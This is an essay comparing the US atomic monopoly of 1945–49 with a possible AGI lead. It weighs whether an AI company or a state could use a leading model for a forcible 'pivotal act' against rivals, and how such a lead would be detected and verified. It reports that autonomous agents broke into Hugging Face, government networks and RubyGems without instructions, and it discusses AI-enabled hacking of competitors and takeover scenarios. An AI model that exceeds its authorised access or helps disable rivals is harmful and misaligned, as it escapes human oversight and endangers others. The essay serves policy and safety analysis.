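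The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the atomic program from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. A joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission. The government became the only legal owner of the materials that could fuel a bomb, so no American company could lawfully have built one.

In July 1948, a month into the Berlin blockade, the Secretary of Defense asked Truman to give the armed forces custody of the atomic bombs. Truman refused, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept them. In September, a National Security Council paper reserved the decision to use them to the president. To drop a bomb, the president had to order it, the commission had to hand it over and the air force had to fly it to the target. A general who wanted a preventive war could not start a nuclear one on his own, because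 the commission held the bombs.

An AI company has no such division of control, because it trains the model, stores the weights and decides what the model will do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says that his company has begun working with outside evaluators and proposes a law that would embed them in AI companies. These evaluators might notice a plan to attack rivals and report it. But the company would not need their permission to go ahead, whereas the air force needed the commission's.

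### What a company lacks

A company that damaged a competitor's computers would commit a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by American intelligence agencies. So an attack on a Chinese data centre could be legal in the United States if the National Security Agency carried it out but a crime if OpenAI did. As far as anyone knows, no American official has been prosecuted for carrying out the Stuxnet attack on Iran.

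In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. The task force's targets include companies that break the law as well as foreign states and criminal gangs, according to *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bracewell.

A company also cannot defend itself against a government. Its chips are in buildings that the police can enter, and they run on electricity that others can cut off. A firm with superintelligence might be able to prevent this, but one that had only just built AGI probably could not. It would need its government's consent, or have to finish before the government understood what was happening.

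A company also has no mandate from voters, who could have removed Truman in 1948. Its chief executive answers to a board and to shareholders, who want the company to make money. Even a lawful attempt to restrain competitors makes people suspicious. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposed legislation "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot.

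### What a company may have

A company can act much faster than a government. President Trump's new AI task force has 120 days to produce its first report, about as long as the average lag Epoch measured between leading and open-weight models. A government that waited for one such report before deciding could use up the whole lead. A chief executive might decide in an afternoon, after consulting perhaps five people. Involving so few people would also reduce, though not eliminate, Bostrom's problem of conspirators who may turn on one another.

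Companies also know what their models can do before anyone else does. According to Ya Libnan, Anthropic disclosed at the end of November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack is not an immediate danger because it needs an impractical amount of computing power. But Anthropic knew about it first, and a company that wanted to use such a discovery against its rivals would have had good reason to keep it secret.

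The bomb had to be flown to its target, while AI companies already have systems running in many countries. Their models have also broken into other organizations' systems without the companies intending it. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) reports that during 2026, autonomous agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Australian government networks and the code library RubyGems without explicit instructions to do so. This is far from being able to disable every rival, but agents told to attack might do more.

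Force may not be a company's best option. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly described three ways the race to superintelligence might end. All accounts come from The Information, which relied on people familiar with an internal meeting. In the first ending, an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants audits powerful AI before release. In the second, the main laboratories merge or work under one roof. In the third, one developer's self-improving AI makes it so rich that it can cut its rivals off from chips or "melt everyone else's GPUs", as The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* quotes him. Altman called this ending the "Eliezer plan", after Yudkowsky, and told his staff it was "terrible".

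The economic version of the third ending would suit a company better than an attack would. A firm can legally buy chips, outbid competitors and refuse to sell to them, at least until competition authorities object. But in Sytsma's model an economic lead takes years to become overwhelming, so governments would probably have plenty of warning, which they might not get at all if the company relied on hacking.

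### Would the government take over first?

Bostrom expects governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they think is close to an intelligence explosion. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that by around 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington will be frightened enough to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. He expects a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site soon afterwards. If they are right, the leader will be a state rather than a company, and the comparison with the 1940s will be closer.

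The argument against this prediction is that armies mostly bought electricity, steel and computing from private suppliers, even though these were enormously expensive and essential to armies, as AGI will be. A country can let everyone have electricity and jet engines and still be the only one that can build a particular bomber, as long as it keeps the last few steps secret. The state controls an unusually large share of the production of nuclear weapons. On this view, an AI model is more like electricity, because it becomes a weapon only after someone combines it with secret data and military equipment.

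This argument works well for the AI of 2024, when models needed a lot of help to do useful work, but it is weaker for AGI. If a model can do nearly all intellectual work, it can presumably do much of the combining as well, and a spy who steals its weights gets most of what matters. The government would then want to protect the model itself, but it could do that without owning the company. It might offer help with security in return for a say in important decisions, and threaten the company if it refused.

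Full nationalisation might also be slow. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to seize an AI company might need a new law, and Congress would have to pass it while the lead still mattered.

A worse possibility for anyone relying on the government is that officials act too late. The first demonstration that convinces them may come from an AI that can already do AI research, when several groups have the chips and knowledge to copy it. By then, a takeover might no longer give the government a monopoly.

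### The position in December 2026

The US government had not taken over any leading AI company by early December 2026. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn it into regulation.

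On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Clayton is a lawyer with no background in the technology industry. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes the force as a body that coordinates federal policy and reports to the president, rather than a conventional regulator. Unlike the Manhattan Project, it will not do its own research. But Clayton runs the agencies that would have to find out how close a company or a foreign government was to AGI, and he has told the press that "the risk of not being first is high".

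The companies' promises are becoming more specific. After a meeting with the task force on 3 December, the White House said the companies would set up internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant partly to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", which addresses the risk of an AI that disobeys the company. If the chief executive ordered the AI to attack a competitor, the attack would not be unexpected, and only the auditor or the board committee might object.

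State laws go further in some respects. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It also protects certain employees who report such risks. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws could expose a dangerous project. But the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which would hardly deter a company that expected to control the world's AI.

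The government has also used its existing powers. Inc. Russia reports that in June it imposed export restrictions on Anthropic over possible weaknesses in the company's model Fable, and that Anthropic temporarily closed access to the model. The same month, Trump said the government might take shares in leading AI companies, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The Fable case suggests that the government may not need shares to control an AI company, and shares would not necessarily be enough.

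Several companies now say they want binding rules. Ya Libnan reports that Amodei suggested letting the government block training or releases, and requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The pause would probably do more to prevent a pivotal act than anything in the accord. If every company obeyed it, the lags between them would stay about the same, but the leader could not use its newest model to pull away quickly. But an American law would not bind Chinese laboratories, and a leader four months ahead could lose half to three-quarters of its lead to a rival that ignored the rule.

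The power to block training or releases would not be enough by itself. A company planning a pivotal act could finish training its model and then use it without releasing it.

These events partially test Critch's hope that companies can show alarming capabilities to outsiders and get help in regulating them. The companies have asked publicly for this help, and officials have seen AI agents break into real systems. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject in September, the result was a voluntary accord but no new federal law. This is some progress, but it is slow compared with a four-month lag.

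### Would the staff go along with it?

Critch has doubts about staffing a pivotal act, because the company must recruit people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. They will find it hard to cooperate honestly with other laboratories, which will avoid them in turn. As the company grows, its staff will know each other less well. A new employee who expresses ordinary doubts will look like an outsider, and colleagues will start to wonder who might abandon the plan. In 2022 Critch said that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured forcible pivotal acts, but that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to share their view.

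An episode at OpenAI partly supports him. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, which summarises a New Yorker investigation, executives once discussed making money by playing world powers off against one another, perhaps through a bidding war. They reportedly dropped the idea after employees talked about quitting. OpenAI denies ever taking such a plan seriously. If the account is right, the staff stopped a plan far milder than a pivotal act.

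Staff have more power over an AI company than scientists had over the Manhattan Project. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and about seventy colleagues signed a petition urging Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused published surrender terms. The petition went through official channels, and Truman probably did not see it before Hiroshima. Joseph Rotblat is usually named as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. By contrast, more than 1,100 AI employees signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. Skilled people who are unhappy with one AI company can also usually find work at another. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices.

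But worried employees would not necessarily oppose a pivotal act. Ya Libnan reports that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. People who think their own company's models are unsafe may worry even more about a careless competitor's, and the argument for pivotal acts is most persuasive to people with that worry.

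Employees can also protect a leader from outside control. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board committee under the White House accord might face the same pressure. If AI takes over more of the research, a company will need fewer people, so their agreement will matter less.

### Could state control be worse?

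A company that shut down all other projects would have less right to do so than an elected government. The difference is largest at home, where courts, elections and a legislature can limit what a government does, and much smaller abroad. Chinese citizens elect neither the US president nor the board of OpenAI, just as Soviet citizens had no vote on Truman. Since many of the projects that a pivotal act would stop are in other countries, nationalising the leader would not give it the consent of most of the people it coerced.

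Private control probably makes a forcible act less likely. A reader of Critch's essay suggested that technical and political ability can partly replace each other. Truman had a great deal of political power but, until 1948, very few bombs. A company would have little political power and would also have to withstand its own government, so it would need a more capable AI than a government would to achieve the same result. If its AI were that capable, the law and the police would restrain the company much less.

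It is harder to predict what a company would do. An observer in 1948 had to understand one president and his advisers. With AGI, any of several chief executives could make the decision, depending on whose company builds it first, and each could change their mind without telling anyone. Still, AI companies are not good at keeping secrets. Altman's remarks about the three endings reached the press within about two weeks.

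People who want public ownership think these decisions are too important to leave to businessmen. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. A single public project would also end the race between American companies, so it could be more careful without falling behind a domestic rival.

The opposite view is that a state with AGI is more dangerous than a company, because it already has an army, a police force and the power to keep its work secret. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* treats the wartime project as a warning about what happens when the state takes over science and replaces open inquiry with national rivalry. A government project would also frighten foreign governments more than a company's would. Under MAIM's reasoning, they might sabotage a Pentagon data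 centre sooner than a commercial one, though they would have little reason to treat the two differently if they expected the Pentagon to take over the company later.

A state, unlike a company, could also legally authorise the hacking involved in a pivotal act, describe it as national defence, and send soldiers or inspectors to prevent anyone from rebuilding. Nationalisation would therefore probably make a pivotal act both more legitimate and more likely. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether one thinks the act should happen.

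Congress could divide control of the most powerful models, as the government did with the bomb in 1948. One organisation would hold the weights, and another would have to approve any use of the models against other projects. This would be harder to enforce than it was with bombs. The Atomic Energy Commission could count its bombs and lock them up, but a company could hand over its weights and keep a copy.

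## How would anyone know that a lead had begun or ended?

The American monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, but the public did not learn of it for twenty-five days. It might have taken much longer if the air force had not begun searching the sky for radioactive dust a few months earlier.

### Detecting the Soviet test

In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked what the United States was doing to detect foreign atomic tests. It was doing nothing. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* says James Forrestal, then Secretary of the Navy, could not believe this and said, "Hell! We must be doing it!" That September the army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, gave the job to the air force.

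Oppenheimer thought that debris from a distant explosion would be too fine and too thinly spread to collect. Frederick Henriques, a scientist at Tracerlab, calculated that the hot vapour would condense into larger particles, and American tests in the Pacific in 1948 proved him right. Regular patrols from Alaska began in April 1949, so a Soviet test in 1947 would probably have gone unnoticed.

On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with paper filters exposed to the air. Northrup and Rock, in an account first published in the CIA's classified journal, say that one filter gave 85 counts a minute on a radiation counter. The air force had lowered its alert threshold from 100 to 50 at the beginning of August. A second filter from the same flight gave 153, so the air force would probably have detected the Soviet test even with the old threshold, but by a small margin.

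This was the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had all had natural causes, such as volcanic eruptions, so the air force sent up more aircraft. By 16 September, 92 special flights had brought back more than 500 radioactive samples. The Americans alerted Britain on 10 September, and the British found more debris north of Scotland.

Tracerlab dissolved the filters and separated the radioactive isotopes, which decay at different known rates. Molybdenum-99, for example, loses half its radioactivity in about 2.75 days, and barium-140 in about 12.75 days. An atomic explosion produces them in a known ratio, and the ratio of molybdenum to barium then halves every 1 ÷ (1/2.75 − 1/12.75), or about 3.5, days. If it has fallen to an eighth of its original value, the explosion happened about ten and a half days ago. Other pairs of isotopes should give the same date. If they don't, the material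 probably came from something like a reactor, which produces isotopes over a long period.

According to Invention & Technology, Tracerlab's date was off by only an hour. The reports sent to the White House more cautiously gave a range of about four days. The debris also showed that the bomb had a plutonium core and a uranium shell.

The CIA's director told Truman on 9 September about "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific, but according to Foreign Policy, American intelligence could not yet say what had caused it. Ten days later a panel of four experts reviewed the evidence. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war, chaired it, and Oppenheimer was a member. The panel heard from Tracerlab, Los Alamos, the British and the navy, which had found fission products in rainwater, and agreed that the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb. Meanwhile,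 a Pentagon research board ordered a halt to spending on the detection programme, and officials had to get the order reversed.

Truman still hesitated. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of Michael Gordin's history *Red Cloud at Dawn*, discusses his reasons. In his reply to the reviewers, Gordin mentions at least two earlier scares about a Soviet bomb, the devaluation of the British pound that month, and a CIA forecast, made while the debris was being analyzed, that the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before 1951. Truman said at the time and afterwards that he did not believe the Soviet Union had an atomic weapon. The historian Barton Bernstein suspects that Truman clung to this comforting belief while acting as if it were false.

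He nevertheless announced an "atomic explosion" on 23 September. History News Network says the White House wanted to announce the test before the Kremlin could boast about it. Northrup and Rock add that officials were still discussing whether to wait for more analysis when they learned by telephone that a rumour was about to reach the press. Gordin, however, thinks the Kremlin never intended to announce the test.

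### A forecast that was four years out

Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that official forecasts became more precise but less accurate over the three years before the first Soviet test. In October 1946 the CIA's predecessor expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 the CIA doubted that there would be one before 1953. From July 1948 it gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and it repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

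The analysts had little evidence. They relied mainly on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union was short of good uranium ore, and on how long each step had taken the Americans. Some of their information was true but misleading. The July 1948 estimate, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, reported that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. That would have encouraged anyone who already expected a Soviet bomb to take a long time.

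After the Soviet test, the CIA's director told Congress that his agency had been wrong by only "a few months". That is roughly right for the earliest date the agency had thought possible, but the date it had thought most probable was off by nearly four years. An American government that decided in 1948 to build up its forces and confront Stalin in 1951 would have expected to act two years before the first Soviet bomb, but would have acted two years after it. If the filters had not detected the test, that government might have attacked the Soviet Union without knowing it had nuclear weapons.

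### What the test settled

After 23 September 1949, nobody needed forecasts to know whether or when the Soviet Union would be able to build a bomb, and each government knew that the others had heard the same news. Senator Tom Connally pointed out in a closed hearing that October that even the Russians had not known they had the bomb until it went off. The bombing of Hiroshima had made the American lead common knowledge in the same way four years earlier.

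The test was the clearest possible signal that the American monopoly had ended, but it did not show how strong the Soviet Union was. Burr says that the Soviets had only a handful of usable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not make them in quantity until 1953. Yet in October 1949, American air force intelligence estimated that Soviet bombers could already attack the north-western United States and return home. Moscow encouraged such overestimates by hinting that it had possessed the bomb since 1947.

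### Would AGI have a test?

A bomb either explodes or it doesn't, but AI improves gradually and unevenly, so observers have to choose which abilities to measure and what score counts as AGI. In September 2026, a single model got two very different scores on one of the best-known tests.

The test, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI into unfamiliar games without instructions, and it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with another. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. On the standard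 harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much reasoning it was set to do.

The higher score is probably the better guide to what OpenAI could do with its model, since a company using its lead would use every feature it had. The standard harness is better for comparing models, because it is the same for all of them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many articles, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is about eight times Sol's score rather than thirteen.

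OpenAI itself had found Sol's low scores puzzling. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that Sol scored three times as high once it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. A developer can therefore underestimate its own model for a while because of how it runs the model. Los Alamos could misjudge beforehand how large its first explosion would be, but it would know afterward whether the explosion had happened.

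Astra's score did not settle whether it was AGI. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model had reached the limit of the test. ARC Prize agreed that Astra had used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels, but it declined to call the model AGI because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks. ARC Prize also defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Under the more common definition, which concerns doing intellectual work, a model that learned slowly but had already learned most jobs would qualify.

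METR avoids this dispute by measuring how long a task an AI can do. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to the AI's successes and failures. The "50 per cent time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts the AI will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in August 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If an AI succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its time horizon is longer than any task METR has tried, and the estimate depends on the shape of the curve. METR had already more than doubled its supply of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

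Near this limit, small choices in the analysis change the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on older ones. If horizons double every four months, 20 per cent equals about five and a half weeks of progress, or a third of a four-month lag. In a separate note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) says that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best. METR adds that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. An AI that could do sixteen hours of programming might then manage only ten to twenty-five minutes of that work, and it is unclear whether it should count as doing nearly all intellectual work.

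Outsiders cannot test a model that its developer keeps secret, but secrecy can reveal that a project exists. During the war, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov published a paper on nuclear fission and noticed that no one responded in American journals. He concluded that American physicists had stopped publishing because they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin about it. Silence would be harder to interpret in AI, where companies already keep much of their research secret.

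### What can outsiders see?

The size of an AGI project is the best reason to think it would be noticed. A big data centre needs large buildings, cooling equipment and a connection to the power grid. Satellites can photograph the site, local officials usually have to approve it, and somebody has to sell the owner the chips. An observer can also estimate the number of chips from the site's electricity use. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a site that draws 300 megawatts can run about 200,000 of them.

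This is more than the Americans knew about the reactor in the Urals. A leader could use it to identify which companies and countries were serious competitors, and to rule out most of the rest. It could also provide some warning, because data centres take years to build.

The same data centre can train a new model, run an old one for customers, or do both. Suppose an observer knows how many chips a rival has but not whether it uses 10 or 90 per cent of them for training. The estimate of the rival's training power is then uncertain by a factor of nine. If the observer also cannot tell whether the rival's algorithms are up to date or a year behind, and a year of progress makes training three times as efficient, the total uncertainty is a factor of 27. A rival that has stolen a finished model would not need a new training centre. An observer needs someone inside, such as an inspector, an employee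 who talks or a spy, to learn which model a data centre holds.

American intelligence also had evidence about Soviet inputs but misread some of it. Steury describes reports from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, which by January 1947 was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium to the Soviet Union every month. The United States made only three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for that much pure calcium was extracting uranium, and analysts calculated that it was enough for 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But they were so sure the Soviet Union lacked the ore that they dismissed this conclusion and decided the Soviets probably had no more than a small experimental reactor.

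A later American assessment, written in July 1949 and held by the National Security Archive, contains a similar mistake. It reports evidence of a completed Soviet plant that looked like one for extracting plutonium, but the analysts suggested that the Soviet Union might have built it before having any plutonium to extract, as the United States had done during the war.

The Bitterfeld case supports both sides of the argument about data centres. Someone who watched the supplies carefully could have seen that the Soviet programme was large. But the analysts interpreted what they saw in light of what they already believed, and Western controls on ore and equipment made them more confident that the West had held the programme back. A government that trusts its controls on chips could similarly dismiss signs that a rival has found a way to do without those chips.

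### Acting on a lead that may not exist

A company planning a pivotal act would have to estimate both its own position and its rivals'. Suppose it thinks it is four months ahead, and that each estimate has a typical error of three months. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the typical error in the lead is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 months, and there is about a 17 per cent chance that the company is not ahead. Errors of this size would not have mattered in 1945, when the lead was 49 months.

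The company might also act on a false alarm. Suppose it has a test for whether a rival is about to build a dangerous AGI, which catches 95 per cent of real cases and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the others. If only one project in a hundred is that close, an alarm is correct about 16 per cent of the time. A second alarm from an independent, equally accurate test would raise this to 78 per cent, and a third to 99 per cent.

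The air force checked an alert by sending another plane, so a false one did little harm. The later evidence came from different laboratories using different methods. Two tests of an AI model may share the same flaw, so their agreement can be weaker evidence. A pivotal act would be a very damaging response to a false alarm, especially if the other project was harmless.

Checking takes time, however. The United States needed about two and a half weeks from the first filter to the panel's verdict, around one-seventh of a four-month lag. An AGI leader that insisted on the same certainty would have to check within the usable time, and evidence about a hidden model might take longer to collect than dust. Earlier false alarms can also make people wait too long. By Gordin's account, they were one reason Truman was slow to accept the real one.

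### Making others believe it

A leader may know that it is ahead and still fail to convince anyone. A government will give in to a threat if the harm threatened, multiplied by the chance that the threat is real, is greater than the harm of giving in. If giving in would do half as much harm as being attacked, the government has to think the threat is more than 50 per cent likely to be real. After Hiroshima nobody could reasonably doubt that the bomb worked, although Stalin could doubt that Truman would use it. A company whose evidence was test scores would find it much harder to convince a government that its threat was real.

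The leader could demonstrate its power, but a safe demonstration might not prove enough. Solving a famous mathematical problem would show that the AI was clever without showing that it could break into a guarded data centre. Breaking into one would be more convincing, but the owner might treat this as an attack and would try to fix the weakness the AI had used.

Vague hints are unreliable too. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new and unusually destructive weapon, without saying that it was atomic. Stalin showed little interest, and Truman concluded that he hadn't understood. But Stalin's spies had told him about the project before Truman learned of it. An AI company might likewise think its lead is secret when a foreign government already has the details.

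Believing in a lead that does not exist may be more dangerous than missing a real one. A rival may sabotage a project it believes is ahead, whether or not it is. If the rival thinks it must act before the AI is finished, it has to rely on forecasts, which can be wrong. The CIA, for example, expected the Soviet bomb later than it came. A government that expected AGI too early could attack a project that was years from success, perhaps because a press report had compared two scores from different evaluation harnesses.

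If a rival wrongly suspected a developer of having AGI, the developer would find it hard to prove otherwise. A country can prove that it has a bomb by exploding one, but the Soviet Union could not have proved in 1948 that it had none without opening every secret site to foreigners. Similarly, inspectors allowed to examine a company's weak models would still wonder whether it was hiding a stronger one.
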